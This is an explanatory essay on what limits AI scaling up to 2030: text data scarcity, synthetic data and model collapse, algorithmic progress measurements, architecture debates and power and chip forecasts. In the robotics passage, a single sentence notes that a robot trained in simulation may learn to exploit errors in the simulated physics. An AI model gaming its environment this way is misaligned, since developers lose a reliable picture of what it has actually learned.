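Language models can generate as much text as anyone will pay for. On the central estimate of the stock, the example run is 520 trillion tokens short. A model with 100 billion active parameters would take about 10^26 FLOP to generate the missing tokens, or 0.05% of the run's budget. A model as large as the one being trained would take 4.3 × 10^28 FLOP, about a fifth of the budget. Either model would use a larger share of the run's chip time than of its FLOP budget, because chips generate text less efficiently than they process it.

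Making generated text useful is much harder than producing it. A model trained only on another model's output can lose rare knowledge, and the loss grows if developers repeat the process. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model generates 10,000 documents to train its successor. Even if the fact is equally likely to appear in each generated document, there is a 37% chance that none of them will include it. The successor then could not learn the fact or pass it on. After several generations, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic, an effect called model collapse.

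Keeping human text in the mixture prevents much of this loss, because each new model is still trained on the rare fact. According to Villalobos and colleagues, greater variety in the training data also helps. Collapse is therefore a serious danger mainly for developers who replace human text rather than add to it. Synthetic text also has to contain something the new model would not have learned from the original. Rewriting an encyclopedia article may help a model learn the article's facts, but it adds no new ones.

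Musk told Penn that synthetic data makes hallucinations more likely, and compared using it to an AI writing an essay and then grading it. The comparison is fair when nothing else checks the AI's work, but in some fields a program can. Rogelberg notes that Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, on 100 million synthetic examples.

### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues count each image and each second of video as about 30 tokens of text. On that basis, they estimate that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion tokens of video. The video estimate implies about 1.4 million years of footage. Adding both to the 510 trillion tokens of unfiltered text would roughly quadruple the total. With datasets growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, that would postpone a shortage by less than two years.

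In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that images, video and audio might triple the data available for training. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so three times the data would allow nine times the compute. It would also raise a stock of 300 trillion tokens to 900 trillion, enough for the example run if every parameter is active. This comparison depends heavily on how much a model learns from each second of video. A model may learn very well from video how objects move, but it would probably learn subjects such as tax law poorly that way.

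Private text is plentiful but hard to get. People uploaded an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024, much of it to places that search engines can't reach. Content platforms and messaging services each have about 1,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that private text could delay a shortage by about a year and a half. But using it would seriously violate people's privacy, and competing companies own different parts of it.

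Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying a few thousand specialists to write about subjects the web covers badly makes more sense than buying ordinary text this way.

### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can turn a small amount of human work into a lot of training data. A developer collects problems and a way to check the answers, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a computer program. If a problem takes 200 tokens to state and the model makes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the developer gets 10 million tokens of training data.

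These tokens can't simply be added to the stock of text. A check that reports only success or failure provides at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt was. Problems that the model always or never solves don't help distinguish good methods from bad ones. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the latest model.

In spring 2025 Nesov doubted that reinforcement learning could replace pre-training on new text. He cited an experiment that compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the original models solved more when allowed many. The crossover came between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that the training mainly helped the models find solutions they could already produce occasionally.

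AI's contributions to new mathematics and the later gains from reinforcement learning have weakened that doubt. Better pre-training and much more compute for each answer also contributed, so these results don't show how much of the new ability came from practice. But they make it hard to argue that AI progress must stop when new human text runs out.

### How far compute can replace data

Most of these methods use extra compute to reduce the need for new data. Each additional pass through a text takes as much compute as processing new text of the same length. Combining models requires training several of them, and reinforcement learning requires the model to generate its own attempts. A developer can also train a larger model on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could provide gains equivalent to using up to about 100 times more compute before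 progress levels off.

This is good evidence for ranking compute ahead of data, but each further saving in data takes more compute. In one of Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, with 100 million tokens of text, the best result took about 7,000 times as much compute as a single pass with a model of the recommended size, and it cut the error by more than half. A developer with a large supply of idle chips might accept that trade, but nobody could afford that much extra compute for a leading model.

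Estimates of the data limit are very uncertain, even with generous allowances for images, repetition and other sources. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast was 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Because compute depends on the square of the amount of data, a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of more than 3,000-fold in compute. Epoch AI still expected power, and then chips, to limit training before data did. But if the largest models use experts as Nesov describes, 400 trillion tokens would be enough for only 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

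Other researchers are divided. Bengio and colleagues name data and energy as possible causes of slower progress before 2030, but report that more compute for initial training still improves models. Cunningham and colleagues list several papers that consider data a potential bottleneck. They also cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that data won't hold progress back because most improvements in methods let models learn more from the same data. A separate question is whether a different architecture would learn more from the same text, as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) suggests.

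In 2024, leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data. Villalobos and colleagues expected that to reverse if data became the bottleneck, so the spending is also some evidence that it had not yet done so. The evidence is imperfect because a company that replaces text with reinforcement learning counts much of the cost as compute. Rapidly rising payments to experts for new problems and examples would be a better sign of a shortage.

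For general-purpose language models up to 2030, data is probably the lesser limit. A few modest improvements could close the gap between 300 trillion tokens and 820 trillion. A requirement of 2,800 trillion tokens would be much harder to meet and would make progress noticeably more expensive. Nesov forecasts a slowdown after 2028 partly for this reason.

### Where data is scarce

The comparison between data and computing power is different for languages with little text. After filtering one large web collection, Muennighoff and colleagues found that Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian each had on the order of 100 million tokens of text, and more chips would not create more writing in those languages. Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving in data, tested with 200 million tokens, may be more useful for such languages than for the largest English models.

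Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from. Video shows what people do, but it doesn't record how hard they grip a cup or what a particular robot's motors should do. The robot has to practise, and more computing power won't speed up physical practice. If each attempt takes a minute, a robot needs 190 years to make 100 million attempts, the number of examples AlphaGeometry used. A thousand robots would need about ten weeks, provided that none broke and nobody had to reset the room. Simulation is much faster, but the robot may learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics.

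Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that AI companies are running short of reliable checks against the real world, not of text. They propose commercial supply networks as a source, since payments and deliveries show whether an agent's plan worked. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs such networks and would benefit if AI developers needed them. But their argument explains well why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming. A proof checker can test a million answers a day, while a factory may need a month to find that a new part wears out too soon.

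Real environments can also give misleading results. Ding and Wang consider a purchase that takes six steps, each of which the online service handles correctly 90% of the time. Even a perfect agent would complete only 53% of its purchases on the first attempt. A training program that rewards only completed purchases would often penalise good decisions.

For general AI, work that is hard to check is probably a more serious problem than robotics, because the working definition covers intellectual work. Suppose a company wants to train an AI system to decide which products to develop. The company may wait two years to learn whether one product succeeded, and it never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Experts can judge the decisions sooner, but their judgements are expensive and sometimes wrong. A large company might make a few hundred such decisions in a decade, far too few for a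 training method that needs millions of attempts.

Developers hope that skills from checkable tasks will carry over to this kind of work. A model that has learned to plan, notice errors and test its assumptions in programming may also do so when advising a business. The more skills carry over, the less specialized data each new field requires. Customers can also provide data by correcting an agent's work, and companies with more computing power can serve more customers. But customers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and many mistakes in a long-term plan take years to appear.

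## Whether general AI needs a new architecture

People who say that AI needs a new architecture may mean that a better one would save compute, that transformers can't acquire some ability no matter how large they are, or that the right architecture is the main thing still missing for general AI. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

Researchers can test whether a design saves compute by training it and a transformer to the same error and comparing the compute each took. This comparison can't show that transformers can't learn a given ability. That would require a mathematical proof, or a task on which their scores stay flat for years while compute, data and training methods all improve. Someone who thinks design is the main thing missing must also show that the available chips, power and data would be enough if the right design existed.

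### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that models reach the same performance with less compute. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers usually measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from extra compute, and credit the rest to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the way economists estimate productivity growth. The remainder also includes gains from better training data, which few people would call an algorithm.

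In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as using 22,000 times more compute. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so Ho and colleagues concluded that it had contributed more than better methods.

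Switching to the transformer network reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 46. That equals about two years of progress at the average rate, or a fifth of the total progress on a logarithmic scale.

The extrapolation was open to doubt from the start, because no comparison in the data showed a gain anywhere near 22,000 and the calculation did not allow for the possibility that a new method saves more in a large model than in a small one. It also left out the fact that some laboratories have better methods than others at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho concedes that these differences between laboratories could make the true rate as much as nine times slower. The estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is ten times a year, with an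 80% range of 2 to 50.

If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to explain because the two designs don't look very different.

### What the transformer network was worth

Before 2017, most leading language models were recurrent networks, of which the LSTM is the best-known type. These networks process text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. A transformer can access every earlier token directly.

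Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same error.

| Improvement | Compute needed without it |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 times as much |
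| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| A rotary code for word order instead of the original code | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Less than 1.05 times |

Four changes made since 2017 saved less compute together than their separate results suggest. Multiplying those results gives 3.55, but a network without any of the four needed only 1.33 times the compute. Removing one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

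They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each family. The error above the unavoidable minimum fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.093 for the modern transformer, −0.089 for a transformer with older parts and −0.067 for the LSTM. Most of the change in the exponent came from switching from LSTMs to transformers, and later improvements to the transformer added little.

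Because the exponents differ, the transformer network's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer network to reach an error of 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The fitted exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer network's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. Because savings multiply, they measured each one's share by its logarithm:

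| Source of the saving by 2023 | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformer networks | 352 | 72% |
| Splitting compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues advised | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

At the small scale of the experiments, all the changes tested together cut the computing power needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises that factor to 76. A university group with a few chips has therefore gained far less from a decade of new methods than a company training the largest models.

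This also changes what a figure like "three times a year" means. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer network with experts, and companies had only kept adding compute, efficiency would still appear to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the gap widens with scale. It would not rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer network.

The total of 3,360 is far less certain than the direction of the result. The largest LSTM runs used about 10^17 FLOP, so the curves are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the exponents by up to 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues found little published advice on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. But an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, so poor tuning is less likely to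 explain the whole difference.

Experiments indicate that most algorithmic progress in pre-training came from one change of architecture, the switch to the transformer, whereas Genewein and colleagues attribute algorithmic progress mostly to many small changes that add up. Another new architecture could in principle matter as much as the transformer did, but the transformer's advantage became so large only because companies kept buying more compute.

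### Better designs or better data?

Neither Ho's estimate nor Gundlach's separates architecture from data very well. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separated them by training each year's published model design on each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer text reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

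Patel and Han warn against concluding that design hardly mattered. Many changes keep training stable or let a model handle longer texts, and the largest runs would fail without them. A test with small models does not show that benefit. Small models may also gain more from carefully chosen text, because they have less capacity to spare for what they learn from poor text.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, gives another breakdown. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a small modern model called nanochat matches it for $73. The post suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. These are guesses by someone who has never trained a language model, but they are close to Patel and Han's results. Excluding the transformer network, the post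 puts the total gain from core learning methods since 2018 at less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year.

Distillation can also distort these estimates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. A study that counts only the small model's compute will overstate the gain in efficiency, because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

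For the leading models, more compute has mattered much more than better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the training compute of top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the efficiency gains from shared or proprietary methods. Better methods mattered much more for reducing the model size needed to reach a modest score.

A better architecture can save compute, but the changes of the past eight years have saved much less than the headline rates of algorithmic progress suggest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge nevertheless sees signs that architecture is becoming more important again. DeepSeek and Google have adopted bigger architectural changes than the large laboratories did between 2022 and 2024, when they mostly scaled up models and data.

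### The case for a missing idea

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence because they lack a world model. He defines this as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Such a system can plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the action with the best result. LeCun said in April 2026 that almost no AI agents could predict the results of their actions.

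He also objects, in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, that a language model's design limits it to a fixed number of computations on its input. That number is fixed for each token, but a reasoning model can do more computation for an answer by writing thousands of tokens first. The objection is therefore weaker than it was when models answered immediately.

LeCun's best evidence comes from the physical world. In October 2026 he pointed out that no robot can do what an untrained ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours (quoted in The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He accepts that language models excel at programming and mathematics, which he considers more predictable than the physical world. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that leading systems still struggled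 to count objects in an image and to reason about physical space.

A robot's clumsiness matters for intellectual work only if the same weakness affects the planning that work requires. An agent can often do without good predictions. A programming agent, for example, can run its code, read the error message and try again. This works when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, but not for deciding whether to merge two companies, where LeCun's argument is much more convincing.

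LeCun founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models, so he benefits if investors agree with him. Even so, he said that at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path.

Ilya Sutskever, who declared "peak data" in 2024, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people do. They need far more examples, and they can do well on a test but then fail at similar work in practice. He thinks AI is moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research.

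Language models train on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 3 billion tokens in 50 years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion, some 5,000 times as many. Comparing only text understates how much information people learn from, because they also learn from sight, touch and conversation, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

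This weakness makes each new skill expensive. According to *Large language models are general but not that general*, a model trained on the whole public web still has trouble imitating some writing styles or using simple websites reliably, and developers may have to collect or generate a lot of data for each specialised task. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for so much data will slow progress but not stop it. One reason to agree is that a company pays for the data once and every copy of the model then has the skill, whereas training a person benefits only that person. Forethought's argument is weaker for the hard-to-check work described in the section on data.

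Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants systems that keep learning from experience. People often cite him in support of scaling because of his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Its claim, as Ding and Wang summarise it, is that general methods that use a lot of compute beat clever designs based on human knowledge. But in September 2025 Sutton told Patel that language models learn to imitate what people have written and don't learn from the results of their own actions while they work.

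Reinforcement learning does use the results of a model's own attempts, but developers do most of it before release. Afterwards, the model's parameters normally stay fixed. An agent that spends Monday learning how a company keeps its accounts will need its notes to use that information on Tuesday. Notes work well for facts, such as which supplier sends late invoices, but they are a poor substitute for practice for skills that people can't easily put into words.

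François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning puzzles, argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a high score after training on millions of similar problems is poor evidence of it. Drawing partly on his work, Ding and Wang argue that a system which perfectly imitates human text adopts human concepts and is unlikely to go beyond them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training and should be combined with programs that handle explicit rules and facts. Some of the most successful systems do this. AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a program that applies the rules of geometry, and today's agents write and run software. Marcus was therefore right that such combinations are valuable, but developers built them by connecting an existing kind of network to other programs,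 without waiting for a new one.

At the other extreme, Albanie, in *Reflections on 2025*, defends what he calls "The Compute Theory of Everything". He thinks many senior engineers came to accept it that year, after seeing what scale could do in fields they knew well. Albanie works at Google DeepMind, which has more compute than almost anyone, so he too has an interest in the answer. And engineers can be impressed by a large model without knowing how much of its ability came from scale.

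### What the results of 2026 rule out

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen, though one would expect scores on hard, practical work to level off if transformer networks had reached a ceiling. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test appeared in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

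A system that fails at almost six in ten projects can't yet do most intellectual work. But the 2.5% result was not a sign of a fundamental limit, at least for a large part of the work. Freelance projects come with a written description and everything the worker needs, and few depend on months of experience with one client, so they are a weaker test of learning on the job.

The results in mathematics are even clearer. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-found refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve a basic logic problem. Genewein and colleagues list other examples, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December, found that 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, more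 than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

The same analysis looked at a larger set of 300 problems and found that counterexamples, which can require more searching than understanding, made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These results are strong evidence against the idea that systems trained on human text can't go beyond what people already know.

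Success in research mathematics is much weaker evidence about learning from few examples or planning in the physical world. Proofs are unusually easy to check, and LeCun had already excluded mathematics from his criticism. Still, few people in 2024 would have called research mathematics the easy part of building general AI. Critics would be more convincing if they named in advance an intellectual task that they expect larger models to keep failing.

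Very little is publicly known about the architecture of the models behind these results. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that all models at the time used the basic transformer architecture. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the designs of their leading 2026 models, so nobody outside the companies can say whether any changes were small or more radical.

The results weaken the case that general AI needs an undiscovered architecture. Either these models are still ordinary transformer networks, which means transformers can do research mathematics, or they contain an important new design, which means someone has already found it. It is still unknown whether the same systems can learn kinds of work whose results can't be checked quickly.

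### Candidates for a different design

Mixtures of experts are the most successful change to the transformer so far, and they leave most of the network in place. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that experts at most halve the compute needed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this is too low, citing one study that found a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a twentyfold saving at 10^20. Both studies found that the saving grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ. Such models may also need several times as much text for each active parameter (see the section on data), so the saving in compute could make a shortage of data worse.

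State-space models depart further from the transformer by replacing attention. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model, like an LSTM, carries forward a summary of fixed size, so it needs much less computation for long texts. In *Mamba* (2023), Albert Gu and Tri Dao reported that a state-space model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformer networks twice its size.

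A fixed summary can lose details. A 2024 study led by Nvidia researchers compared models with 8 billion parameters and found that pure state-space models were worse than transformers at tasks such as copying from earlier text. A hybrid that kept a few attention layers beat the transformer by 2.65 percentage points on average across 12 tests, and the researchers predicted that it could generate text up to eight times faster. Hybrids are therefore a promising way to save inference compute, but these results don't show that they can learn anything a transformer can't.

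*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) tests a smaller change, which lets the network reuse its internal calculations from the previous token. At a fixed model size, the method needed 27% fewer training tokens to reach the same error. But it requires two passes through the network during training, which adds about 25% to the compute. When text was plentiful, using that extra compute to train a larger ordinary model worked about as well. The design is therefore useful mainly to a developer who is short of data or can't make the model any larger.

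Continual learning would address Sutton's complaint more directly, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. In November 2025, Google researchers proposed a method called nested learning, in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly. Their test model, Hope, had a lower error than a comparable transformer network, but it was much smaller than leading models. A convincing test would have the same system do a job for months and improve without forgetting its other skills.

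LeCun's candidate for a world model is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) explains that JEPA builds an internal representation of its surroundings and makes predictions within that representation, whereas a language model predicts the next word. JEPA can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf in a video of a tree.

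Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* points to V-JEPA 2, a version for video that Meta published in June 2025. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories could then pick up and place objects without any training in those laboratories. This result is impressive for so little robot data, and it supports LeCun's view that world models could help where practice is slow. It provides little evidence about whether world models would be better than language models at law, accounting or research.

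The name also covers more than LeCun's systems. A language model that predicts what a program will do has some kind of model of the program. The disagreement is about whether training on text and computer tasks makes such models accurate enough, and the answer may depend on the kind of work.

### Why a new design is expensive to find

Computers can search for architectures automatically. A search program generates designs, trains a small version of each, and varies the best ones. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained 12,800 small networks this way to find a good design for recognising images. In 2021 other Google researchers used a similar search to improve the transformer. With 500 million parameters, their design needed a quarter as much training compute as an older transformer called T5.

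The search for a new architecture has to judge designs by their small versions, which can mislead badly. On the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM and the modern transformer perform equally well at about 10^13 FLOP. That is well below the range they fitted, so the exact figure is unreliable. But if the curves hold there, a search that gave each candidate less compute than that would have rejected the transformer, one of the most important designs of the past decade.

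The opposite mistake is also common. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers can reduce both errors by training each design at several sizes and comparing how quickly each improves with scale. This requires more training runs, and the largest are the most informative.

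Testing 20 designs, each with 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4, would take 10^26 FLOP in total, almost five times what it took to train GPT-4. A company with a large research budget can afford that, but few universities can. Even after these tests, a design would need a hundred times as much compute to reach Grok 4's scale, and it might fail at larger sizes.

A new architecture also needs its own training settings. To compare their small networks fairly, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates (how much each training step adjusts the parameters) at each of 11 model sizes, or 88 short trials per architecture. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers. An architecture that is better in principle may perform worse at first because nobody has tuned it yet, and researchers may abandon it after a few such results.

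More compute makes a better design easier to recognise if its advantage grows with scale. Forethought imagines a world that never discovered the transformer. With the compute of 2026, even a terrible implementation of it might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and researchers could hardly miss it. On this view, architecture is less of a separate bottleneck than it seems, because companies that can run large experiments will find good designs sooner.

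Gundlach and colleagues conclude that if chips or electricity limit compute, they may also limit the discovery of better methods. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the same experiments more hopefully. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might work harder to get the most from small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The past decade can't settle this, since the largest companies never had to work for long with a fixed amount of compute. But the small savings in Gundlach's low-compute tests suggest that better methods for small runs would be hard to find.

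## How the limits combine in forecasts to 2030

A forecast of the largest training run of 2030 has to combine separate estimates for chips, electricity and data. One approach is to work out the largest run that each input allows and take the smallest. Another is to multiply growth rates. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from rising investment and 3 from better methods. The product is 11.25, which they round down to about 10. If investment stopped growing, the product would be 4.5.

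Multiplying the factors works only if each can grow independently of the others. Chips add no computing power without electricity to run them, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better methods depend partly on growing compute. Looking for the lowest limit is a better way to find where growth might stop.

### Epoch AI's forecast of 2024

Epoch AI took this approach in August 2024. For each limit, it estimated the largest training run that one developer could carry out by 2030:

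| Limit | What one developer could use | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Moving data between chips | Any number of chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

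To estimate how much power a single training run could use in 2030, Epoch AI started with about 40 GW of US data centre capacity and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives about 90 GW. It assumed that websites, ordinary cloud computing and other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. It also assumed that the company with the most capacity would have a third of that and could put 80% of its share into one run, which would then have about 8 GW.

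The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so it depends heavily on how fast total capacity grows. AI would get 11 GW if total capacity grew by 10% a year and 59 GW if it grew by 20%.

Epoch AI based its estimate of the power a run would need on Llama 3.1, whose training required 27 MW for chips and supporting equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW, slightly less than the largest developer would have.

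The central estimate for chips was 100 million H100 equivalents, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP, so power was the tighter limit. The forecast of 2 × 10^29 FLOP also matched the existing trend. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six years of fourfold annual growth multiplies that by about 4,100. Epoch AI's main finding was that the trend could continue until 2030, with little power to spare.

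Epoch AI combined its ranges by simulation and assumed that fast growth in chips tends to come with fast growth in power, since people who invest heavily in one will also invest in the other. This assumption matters a lot when the forecast is the smallest of several limits. Suppose power and chips each have a 50% chance of being sufficient for some very large training run. The chance that both are sufficient is 25% if the two are unrelated, but 50% if they always rise and fall together.

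### What has happened since 2024

Electricity for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. S&P Global expects the United States and Canada to add about 28 GW of data centre capacity in 2026 and 2027. If most of that goes to AI, US AI capacity will reach 30 GW, the level forecast for 2030, by about the end of 2027.

Production of AI computing power has grown about 2.5 times a year, within the range of 1.9 to 2.9 that Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI assumed that factories would make 30% to 100% more AI processors each year and that the processors' performance would improve by 44% a year. By 2026 advanced wafers were scarce, as were packaging and memory. Epoch AI had not expected the wafer shortage, because AI chips needed only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity in 2024.

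Epoch AI also expected power to become a bottleneck before chips, but TSMC's customers reported the opposite in 2026. Epoch AI had allowed for this possibility. It considered power easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and the United States had added 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010.

A single company's bottleneck can also change over time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2026 that memory, server assembly and data centre capacity had each held his company back at different times, according to Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026). The same article reports that the research firm IDC expects no relief from the memory shortage before the end of 2027, and that SK Hynix thinks it could last until 2030.

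The most doubtful assumption is that a developer would put 26% of all AI data centre capacity into one run. In 2025 a leading run used about 2.5%. If that share stayed the same, the largest run of 2030 would get 0.75 GW of the forecast 30 GW, enough for about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, or an eighth of Epoch AI's figure. The forecast therefore describes what the richest developer could do if it put most other work aside for several months. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a run that took 28% of a company's chips for three months would use 7% of its compute for the year, about the same share of its compute budget as OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024.

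If nobody has yet trained a model with more compute than Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training runs would have to grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year from the end of 2026 to reach the forecast 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. This is close to the trend since 2020, but it leaves no room for another pause.

Epoch AI's more ambitious September 2025 report extrapolates that by 2030 the largest training runs will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time of the report, or 5 × 10^29 FLOP if the starting point is Grok 4. The data centres for such a run would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI names three credible reasons growth might depart from the trend: investors or regulators could change course, chips or energy could run short, or AI could automate much of its own development.

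The report projected that the world's installed AI computing power would grow 2.3 times a year. If training runs grew 4.5 times a year, a leading run's share of that power would rise from 2.5% to 40% by about 2029. After that, runs could not grow faster than the supply of chips for much longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that installed computing power is growing 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the share would not reach 40% until about 2034.

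### Longer waits for larger clusters

In a separate 2025 article, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer:

| Investment in compute | What the company needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power station | 2–3 years |
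| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for returns. This matters because investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute, measured by cost, was growing 2.2 times a year. A company growing that fast has to commit to about 1.5 times its current stock before it sees the returns on its latest order if the wait is six months, and to more than ten times if the wait is three years.

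Epoch AI expected investors to be more cautious than that. A trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030 on the existing trend, but Epoch AI predicted that longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

Investors have been bolder than the argument suggests. In August 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that OpenAI had committed to building 12 GW of computing infrastructure by 2030, according to Fakti.bg. OpenAI projects spending about $750 billion on computing power through 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal figure in The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. Even that full amount would fall short of a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030. OpenAI's plan therefore implies some slowdown, though probably a smaller one than Epoch AI predicted.

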